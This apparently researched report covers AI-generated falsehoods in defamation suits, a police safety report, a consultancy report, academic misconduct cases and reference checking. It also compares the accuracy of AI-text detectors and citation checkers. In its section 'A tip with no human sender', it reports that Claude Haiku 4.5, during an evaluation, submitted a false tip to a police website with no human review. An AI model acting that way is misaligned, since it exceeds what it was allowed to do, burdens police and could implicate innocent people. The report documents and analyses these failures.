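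Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has got further with a suit against Google in Delaware. He lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including several that women had accused him of sexual assault and one that he had a criminal record. Google does not claim that any of them are true. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. She decided only that Starbuck could conceivably prove his claims, not that Google was liable. The suit can now move to the stage where each side must hand over evidence.

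On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements the Munich publishers had complained about, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the order is an interim injunction. Google said it would appeal.

### Warnings, belief and fault

OpenAI's warnings helped it win in Georgia. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and already knew that it did. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the accusation as fact.

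Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that the judges disagreed because the summary could be understood without the links and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. They treated it as Google's own statement instead of a list of what other websites say. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) adds two reasons: some of the claims appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

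Four days later, a Berlin court held that users understand these summaries as drawn from other people's websites and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, but the courts disagreed about what an ordinary reader thinks an AI summary is.

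The Munich court's view of readers fits the evidence better, at least for search. Riehl was unusually well informed, so his scepticism is a poor guide to how someone checking up on a publisher will read the first paragraph on a results page. In the trials with members of the public, cautious wording did little to make chatbots sound less confident. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the argument from warnings to get harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

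In Delaware, Adams put off deciding the question of warnings because Google had not shown her which warnings people saw when they asked about Starbuck, or how prominent they were.

Whether anyone believed the statement has also mattered. Goldman (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. There was no evidence that the accusation had hurt Walters's reputation. Tedone thinks a similar claim would be hard to win in England too, where the law requires serious harm. It is also hard to show how far a false answer has spread, because a chatbot may give different people different answers.

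Delaware doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, but Starbuck alleges that one person asked him whether an assault claim was true and that another believed he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He hasn't named either person. He also relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. This number may well be fabricated too, since a chatbot doesn't usually have access to records of what it has told other people. Adams accepted it for now because she had to assume in Starbuck's favour anything that was possible, but he will need better evidence later. Wolf River's customers, if they testify, would be much stronger witnesses.

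Whether the company was at fault may turn out to matter most. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT would probably say something false about him. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says he couldn't show negligence either, because the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and warned users about those that remained. On that reasoning, a company can avoid blame for an error by being more careful than its competitors, even if the whole industry is careless.

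Starbuck's complaints began before the statements he is suing over. He first posted about the problem in December 2023, and a Google employee tried to help him but failed. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement he lists dates from 14 August. Adams doesn't know exactly what the letters said. If the letters identified these falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, that could be evidence of actual malice.

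The Munich court also gave weight to complaints. Grünecker reads the judgment as suggesting that once someone reports a false summary, the search company may have to check that summary against its sources, even if the error isn't obvious. This seems a reasonable rule, because a company can't check every answer in advance but can check the ones people complain about. The rule still depends on victims finding out what a chatbot tells other people about them.

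### The match that never took place

False claims can also mislead officials. On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. A local safety advisory group had decided on 16 October to bar them, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. When the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, the police gave it a written report that listed a match against West Ham on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but that match never took place.

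Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated at the home secretary's request. Someone from the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

The police introduced the invented match eight days after the original decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans, so it can't have caused that decision, although Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the hallucination "had helped police justify the move". Other AI-generated claims may have played a part. Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by a group of MPs, found that a police letter of 10 October already contained some information from an AI search about violence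 at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. IOPC, the police watchdog, says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the dates unless it means the decision to keep the ban in place.

The report had many other errors, and AI doesn't explain all of them. It stated that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke the number was 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that the force suffered from confirmation bias, favouring information that supported what it already thought. People with this bias are unlikely to question a chatbot answer that supports their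 view.

Several people could have caught the invented match. The senior officer who prepared the report and the leaders who approved it should have checked it. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the real match did not help prepare the report. The MPs also criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

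Outsiders exposed the errors. In November, The Sunday Times compared the police account with that of the Dutch police, and on 1 December MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The MPs accepted that he hadn't known about Copilot but criticised him for failing to find out after they asked.

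The ban stayed in place. Guildford has since stepped down, and in August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating him and four others. One of the four is a staff member who allegedly found false information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC stresses that the investigation will not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### A report with a refund

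Deloitte, which Bard had falsely accused in 2023, later gave the Australian government a report that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research that did not exist. The report, for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, was about the use of automated penalties in the welfare system. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

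Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. An official who didn't know her work would have had to look the book up to notice the problem. Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it.

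The department published a corrected version and said that the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte may therefore have reached its conclusions without relying on the false references. If so, the references did little harm to the advice, but they made it look better supported than it was.

### A tip with no human sender

In each of these cases, someone could have stopped the false claim before it reached the authorities. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders without anyone reading it first. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

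The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But the police were left to do all the checking. A more plausible tip that named a real person might not have been marked as spam, and detectives would then have had no sender to question. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### What inquiries can and cannot show

An inquiry can establish who relied on a false claim and when, if the records survive. Cooke's team collected about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of the advisory group's meetings. From these, he could show that the invented match came after the first decision. But he couldn't establish what the Dutch police had told the force in a crucial video call, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes threw them away.

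West Midlands Police might have recommended the ban even without the false claim, because they had genuine intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" before the match. Cooke said that he was inspecting the force, not investigating individual officers, and that his views could change as more evidence arrived.

Publicity largely determines which cases get this much attention. The MPs wrote that they don't ordinarily examine a single force's operational decisions but made an exception because of the public interest. The IOPC gave the same reason for stepping in. If Copilot had generated a false incident for a police report on a small local event, probably nobody would have interviewed 20 people about it.

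Collections of incidents have a similar bias. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Bard submission, *Incident 614*, is based on one news article, The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023). The known victims are mostly people and companies that can attract reporters or pay lawyers, such as a senator, a radio host and two of the world's largest accounting firms. If a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that an applicant is a thief, the applicant may be refused the flat and never learn why.

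## Students accused of misconduct on the word of a chatbot or an AI detector

Students accused of cheating with AI may have no way to disprove the accusation. In 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University-Commerce, emailed his class that he had pasted their final assignments into ChatGPT to check whether it had written them. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT responded that it had written every one. He told the students they would get an "X", a temporary grade that means "incomplete".

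A Reddit post claimed that Mumm had failed the whole class and stopped the students from graduating. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied both claims. It cleared several students. One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others chose to write a new assignment. The university did not say whether it had confirmed any use of ChatGPT in the final assignments, according to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*.

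ChatGPT's answer was also unverified AI-generated text. An ordinary chatbot has no record of what it has written for other people, so it responds to "did you write this?" as it does to any other question, by generating plausible text. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* calls such answers "random", but Mumm's results don't look random, because random answers would not have been "yes" twice for every student. ChatGPT was probably biased toward answering "yes". If so, testing each paper twice only made the mistake look more certain.

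Mumm could have discovered this by pasting in his own writing. NBC 5 describes a Forbes writer who did so, and ChatGPT responded that it had written his sentences.

### A score that nobody can inspect

AI detectors are built for the job that Mumm gave ChatGPT. Many of them measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the essay and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. If the probabilities of *N* words are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the text's perplexity is:

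(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A perplexity of 20 means that each word was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Chatbots favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, as does the writing of people with small vocabularies.

Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors, says GPTZero uses perplexity along with "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies through the text. The other two, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers, which are programs trained on many human and AI texts until they can tell them apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the program wrongly flags as AI and train it further on those.

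Detector scores are often ambiguous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical instructor who gets the result "98% AI-generated". This could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Scores from different detectors also aren't comparable. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found the cutoff score that best separated human-written from AI-written novel excerpts. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.003 for Originality.ai and 1 for Pangram.

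The plagiarism expert Jonathan Bailey calls AI detectors "black boxes" in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. When plagiarism software finds a match, a disciplinary panel can compare the two passages, and the student can argue that the match is a quotation or a common phrase. An AI detector gives them no second passage to compare, so the student can't point to a mistake in the result.

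### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 and joined a support programme for autistic students. That November he submitted an essay, written with help from one of the programme's tutors, for a course on world civilisation. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism-detection software, gave it an AI score of 100%.

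According to the judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Oelze then reported Newby for using AI. Newby denied it and cited two other detectors that his parents had tried, ZeroGPT and one from the writing assistant Grammarly. Both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, told Newby that he had broken the rules and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze wrote to Newby the next day that he had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision, but that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again. Newby appealed, and Lacombe turned him down two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough.

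Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation, which left the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its own rules. It had given Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice. Lacombe had ignored the results from the other detectors and ruled on an appeal against his own decision.

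The email seems weaker evidence than Marber suggests. In it, Oelze advised Newby to write back that he disagreed, but didn't withdraw his accusation. The parents' results would not have proved much either, since detectors miss some AI text and worried parents can keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. But when one detector scores an essay at 100% and two others score it at 0%, somebody should at least ask which is wrong.

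Marber decided only that Adelphi had acted without good grounds and against its own rules. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but she made no such finding. She also did not decide whether Turnitin's detector works, though Adelphi had defended it in court papers as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. Her court, the Supreme Court in Nassau County, is a state trial court despite its name.

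Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on the case, according to EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University*. The penalty he faced was a workshop, but CBS News reports that his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could get him expelled.

Students can sometimes overturn a penalty without suing. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F given for supposedly AI-generated work. Suing can make the accusation more public. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a University of Michigan student who is suing over discipline for unauthorised AI use can't do so as a "Jane Doe", so anyone who searches for her name may find the allegation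 even if she wins.

### How accurate detectors are

The best-known evidence against detectors is now old. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to 12%.

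All seven detectors also wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to agree on three essays at most. A panel that runs a suspicious essay through a second detector may therefore learn less than it expects.

Commercial detectors have done much better in newer tests. Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used thousands of application essays for an American master's programme, the closest of the three sets to coursework. Since ChatGPT came out one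 day before the 2022 deadline, they treated any flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive.

| Human writing wrongly flagged as AI | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (cut-off score of 0.5) | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues (per essay, each year) | 0.1–0.3% | not tested | 0–0.1% |

Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is good evidence that the 61% figure doesn't apply to today's best detectors. The finding is less reassuring for students with weak English, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better than many TOEFL takers, and they had time to revise.

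A university can also lose this accuracy by misreading the results. GPTZero's low rates count only essays that it labelled "AI" with high confidence. Both GPTZero and Pangram can label an essay "mixed". If the programme had treated "mixed" as proof of AI use, Pangram would have wrongly flagged at least one essay from 12% of the 2022 applicants, instead of 0.5%.

The choice of detector matters even more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available research detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged all of them and another flagged almost none. Professional editing of the English lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. The authors and their arguments were the same, so these detectors were partly measuring style.

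None of these tests includes Turnitin, whose score started Newby's case. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) notes that Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1% when it launched its detector. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly 2%.

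Detectors also miss AI text, especially when someone has tried to disguise it. In Epoch AI's test, they caught almost every passage that a model wrote from a simple prompt. When researchers gave the model five samples of an author's work and asked it to imitate them, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most categories, though Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Detectors are therefore much more likely to catch a student who pastes in a chatbot's first answer than one who takes steps to disguise the text.

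### Whether universities should use them

OpenAI tells teachers that detectors "cannot" accurately identify AI-generated text. As evidence, it cites a detector it tried to build, which labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. Newer tests contradict such a broad claim, and OpenAI isn't neutral, because it is expanding its business with universities.

Defenders of detectors can also point out that a university that switches off its detector may end up relying on lecturers' hunches, which could be less accurate and are just as hard to inspect. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays without software. Given a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers' ratings would have identified the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is approximate because the researchers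 treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct.

Ignoring students' misuse of AI also does harm. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates admitted putting AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. In Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026), Rutgers AI researcher Jim Samuel stresses the need to avoid false accusations but also thinks it would be "very counter-productive" to let students believe they can get top grades by submitting AI-generated text.

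The critics' better argument is that a detector can correctly flag AI use by a student who has broken no rules. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compares a student who uses a model to help with their own work with one who has it produce the whole draft. Commercial detectors often flag both, but in many courses only the second student has broken the rules. None of the false positive rates above include this kind of error. For this reason, Jabarian and Imas recommend that universities set detectors cautiously, even though some cheating will then get through.

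### What share of flags are right

How far a university can trust a flag depends on the base rate, *b*, which here is the share of essays that AI wrote. Let *s* be the share of those essays that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Out of all the essays, the detector correctly flags a share *sb* and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*). The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

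*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags nine, so 90% of the flags are right. If AI wrote 20 of them, the detector correctly flags 17 and wrongly flags about ten, so only 63% are right.

| False positive rate | 1 in 2 essays AI-written | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
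|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 94% | 65% | 26% |
| 61% | 58% | 13% | 3% |

The table assumes that the detector catches 85% of AI-written essays in every case. The 2023 result was alarming because, as the bottom row shows, nearly every flag would have been wrong in a class of non-native speakers where only one or two cheated. In the top row, which is closer to what the best detectors achieved on the admissions essays, most flags are right even when cheating is rare.

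A university doesn't know the base rate of AI use in its students' essays, and it can't get it by counting the detector's flags, because they include false positives and leave out the AI-written essays that the detector missed. The rate also varies between assignments. A take-home essay in a large required course probably attracts more AI use than a personal reflection in a small seminar, so the same detector score is weaker evidence in the seminar.

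Even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations when a university checks every paper. Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. According to Do, the university calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and switched the detector off. The true number would be somewhat lower, because some of the papers were presumably AI-written and can't be false positives. But at that rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do so again. A panel might then take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

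### What a fabricated reference proves

A fabricated reference is better evidence than a detector score because a panel can check whether the source exists. If it does, the student can produce it. If it doesn't, the student was at least careless, because they submitted a reference without looking it up. But a fabricated reference doesn't show who wrote the rest of the essay or whether the student meant to deceive anyone. arXiv can ban researchers for carelessness alone, whereas an accusation of fraud normally implies more.

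The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes, addressed this distinction in three rulings in the summer of 2026. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes the first, about a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose thesis had AI-generated errors in its bibliography. He admitted it at once and explained that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise a finished list. An earlier version contained no invented sources.

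The university still found him guilty of fraud. The main text cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography, and the examiners assumed that AI had invented those as well. The judge searched for them online, which the examiners could have done in a few minutes, and found a suitable source for each, by the named author and from the right year. He cleared the student of fraud.

The other two students lost, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. One, at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, was short of time and had AI compile her bibliographies from scratch. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared what they had asked it and what they had used. She submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for the other. The court held that a bibliography is a full part of the student's work.

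The third student, at Maastricht, denied using AI at all. She said she got years, titles and page numbers wrong because a poor internet connection had forced her to work from memory and incomplete notes. She also has dyslexia. The judge read her notes and didn't find the errors in them. Erasmus Magazine reports that there was no conclusive evidence but that the judge considered fraud the best explanation.

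That ruling is harder to defend. The court's standard is proof "beyond reasonable doubt", and the best available explanation can still leave plenty of doubt. The absence of the errors from her notes is weak evidence on its own, because errors that came from memory wouldn't appear there either. The judge may have had other reasons to disbelieve her, such as the kind of errors she made.

Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal for using AI in a thesis, citing fabricated references as well as academic misconduct.

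### Drafts, interviews and appeals

Do argues that a detector's score can justify a closer look but should never be enough for a verdict. If AI wrote one essay in 50, a flag from the detector in the example would be right 63% of the time. That flag alone would meet the standard in Adelphi's code, which requires only that guilt be more likely than not. Yet if a university punished every student it flagged, more than a third of them would be innocent.

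Drafts are a good second source of evidence because they depend little on how predictable the final text is. If 80% of honest students can produce a convincing version history, compared with 10% of those who had AI write the essay, then in the example with one AI-written essay in 50, a flagged student who produces such a history is about 18% likely to be guilty. The probability is 89% for a flagged student who can't.

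So even when an essay is flagged and has no version history, the student would be innocent about one time in nine. Some honest students have little or no version history because they write in one sitting, work on paper or paste their final text into a new file. A dishonest student can fake one by retyping a chatbot's essay slowly or asking the chatbot for rough drafts. If students learn that universities rely on version histories, more of the guilty ones will fake them, and the 10% in the example will rise.

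A lecturer can interview the student about the essay's argument and why they chose particular sources. This works best soon after submission, before an honest student has forgotten the details. But an interview tests whether the student understands the essay, not whether they wrote it. A student can study a chatbot's essay the night before, and one who is nervous or answering in a second language may explain their own work badly. Newby's support programme is for students with such difficulties, so a poor interview would have been weak evidence against him.

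OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations. These can show whether a student asked for help with grammar or for a complete essay, which no detector can do reliably. They are of little use when a student denies using AI, because a student who didn't use it has no conversations to share, and one who cheated can leave out the incriminating ones.

An independent appeal would have fixed the most obvious fault at Adelphi, where Lacombe reviewed his own decision, but it might not have changed the result. Lacombe wrote that a group of faculty had already reviewed the accusation and accepted it, and a new panel that takes "100%" to mean certainty would probably accept it too. The Groningen student had an appeal, but the appeals board repeated the examiners' mistake about the three missing sources.

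Courts correct only some of these errors. Dutch education judges normally look mainly at whether the university followed its rules, so it was unusual for one to search for the missing sources. In New York, Marber could consider only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. If Adelphi had let Newby bring an adviser, considered his parents' results and given the appeal to someone else, she might well have had to uphold the finding, even if Newby wrote the essay himself.

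## What citation checking can and cannot catch

The Dutch judge who cleared the Groningen student of fraud searched for three missing sources and found them. Anyone can repeat that search, so a citation is easier to check fairly than the authorship of an essay. Conferences now check citations in bulk. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, report that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions outright for fabricated references. At that scale software has to do most of the checking, and a wrong flag can keep somebody's paper from being published.

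### An existence check, step by step

The checker first splits each entry in the reference list into its title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifier. This is hard with a PDF, where columns and page breaks cut entries in two. Li and colleagues found that a conventional rule-based program extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Even their best version, which also used an image of the page, got 3.5% of identifiers wrong. A garbled identifier can make a real reference look invented, as happened in İlter's withdrawn audit.

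The next step is to look up the identifier. Many references carry a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each paper, and the checker compares the title registered under that code with the title in the reference. A faulty code is weak evidence of fabrication. İlter found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. A reference with a working code can still be wrong. One in the same audit carries the correct identifier of CodeMixBench, a real preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but adds two co-authors, alters the title and names a conference. Software that tests only whether the code works would accept it.

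The checker then compares the other details. Software usually scores how similar two titles are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Requiring a near-perfect score flags genuine references that leave out a subtitle, but accepting a lower score lets through chimeric references, whose titles often resemble real ones.

Comparing authors helps, but references written in good faith also contain author errors. When Denny and colleagues examined 225 references with such errors, missing names were by far the most common fault. The comparison also requires finding the real paper, and five of İlter's nine chimeras had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the original.

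Even the journal and year can legitimately differ, because a paper may be published as a preprint and again in a journal. In Rao and Callison-Burch's sample from four fields, 45% of quantum computing papers had both versions, compared with 0.4% of medical papers.

If the identifier is inconclusive, the checker searches databases for the title. One database is rarely enough. Denny and colleagues looked for 113,588 references in the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes many of the field's conference proceedings, and found no match for 65% of them. Most of those works had presumably been published elsewhere. Searching more databases helps, but workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from all of them. İlter found 19 real works that none of the databases in the audit listed. Some databases also block automated searches, which can leave references unchecked.

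A person has to check whatever is left. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references, and a second reviewer searched again for those without a credible record. No search can fully prove that a work doesn't exist. The best evidence of fabrication is a detail that the record contradicts. For example, one reference gave page 36 of a conference volume, but no article in that volume begins on that page.

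### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on three documents. They had already checked the documents' 104 references by hand and found problems with 33, such as incorrect titles, mismatched authors and broken DOIs.

| Tool | Where it searches | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
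|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Three databases | 31 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Stored copies of three databases | 18 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | Eight or more databases | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | Four databases | 24 | 53 |
| RefChecker | Five databases and the web | 32 | 36 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problem references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in these documents. It is designed for PDFs in the layout of computational linguistics conferences, which could explain some of its errors if these documents used another layout.

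Suppose a publisher ran RefChecker on 10,000 references, of which 0.14% were fabricated, the rate in İlter's audit. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all of the 14 fabrications but also flag about 5,060 sound references, so there would be about 370 flags for each fabrication caught. If each flag took five minutes to check, finding each fabrication would take about 31 hours. HalluCiteChecker would produce far fewer flags but catch only about eight fabrications, so its ratio of flags to fabrications would be almost exactly the same.

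This is only an illustration, because the test was too small and unusual to predict what a publisher would see. Badalova and Mayr chose documents that they knew contained hallucinated references. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problems, so a tool that read that PDF badly would have done badly overall. Even if the 71 sound references had been a random sample, RefChecker's actual false positive rate could be from about 40% to 60%. The 33 problems also include real papers cited with faulty details, which İlter's 0.14% excludes.

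In *Phantom References*, RefChecker's developers (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) got a very different result when they ran the tool on accepted papers from four leading computing conferences. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, ignoring differences in year or venue. The software searched the web when the databases didn't settle a case. Under these rules, usually fewer than 1% of references failed, so the false positive rate can't have been much above 1%. If the tool still caught nearly every fabrication, about one in eight flagged references would be fabricated at İlter's base rate, so checking the flags would be manageable.

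Even a small error rate in citation-checking software matters when researchers count papers instead of references. Russinovich and colleagues report that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two likely hallucinated references. If each paper had 50 references and the software wrongly flagged 0.5% of them at random, 2.6% of papers would have two or more false flags. The one-in-twenty figure could therefore be much too high unless someone checked the flagged references by hand.

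### Larger tests

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots and checking tools on 9,442 references in two sets. The first set had 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author. The second had 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly records.

| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: sound ones flagged | Manuscript set: fakes caught | Manuscript set: sound ones flagged |
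|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero's citation checker | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the sound references in the first set but nearly half of those in the second. Shi and colleagues write that the two sets give consistent results, but the statistical test they report covers only how often GPTZero caught fakes. GPTZero's false positive rate rose from 17% on the first set to 47% on the second. References in real manuscripts are messier than those in a database, so a test built from clean records can greatly understate how often a checker flags sound references.

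Shi and colleagues suspect that some chatbots did badly because they didn't always search when told to. Their own tool, which must retrieve evidence before giving a verdict, did best on both test sets. Because they designed both the tool and the test, someone else should repeat the test. Even at the tool's 5% false positive rate, only about one in 40 flagged citations would be fabricated if 0.14% of all citations checked were fabricated.

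Li and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on another set of altered references. When they supplied the references as clean data, it caught 97% of the faulty ones and flagged 6% of the sound ones. When it read them from PDFs, it caught 90% and flagged 5%. These results are encouraging, but they come from altered references, on which GPT-5.2 had also done well. They also aren't comparable with Russinovich and colleagues' figures, because Li and colleagues counted a real paper with the wrong year as faulty, while Russinovich and colleagues would have ignored that error.

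Li and colleagues' tool, CiteTracer, has a third verdict, "potential", for when the evidence doesn't show whether a reference is hallucinated. For example, an author may sign as Kate when the database has Katherine, or a page number may appear in no public record. GPT-5.5 also had this option but labelled 174 of 271 such references hallucinated. An editor who relied on GPT-5.5 could accuse an author because a database was incomplete.

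CiteTracer also labelled 929 of 957 references from rejected conference submissions as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential". Conference organisers had already judged all 957 to be fabricated, so the result shows that the tool misses few fabricated references, but not how often it wrongly flags references from honest authors. Li and colleagues advise editors to check every flag by hand before acting on it, and not to treat an error as proof of intent.

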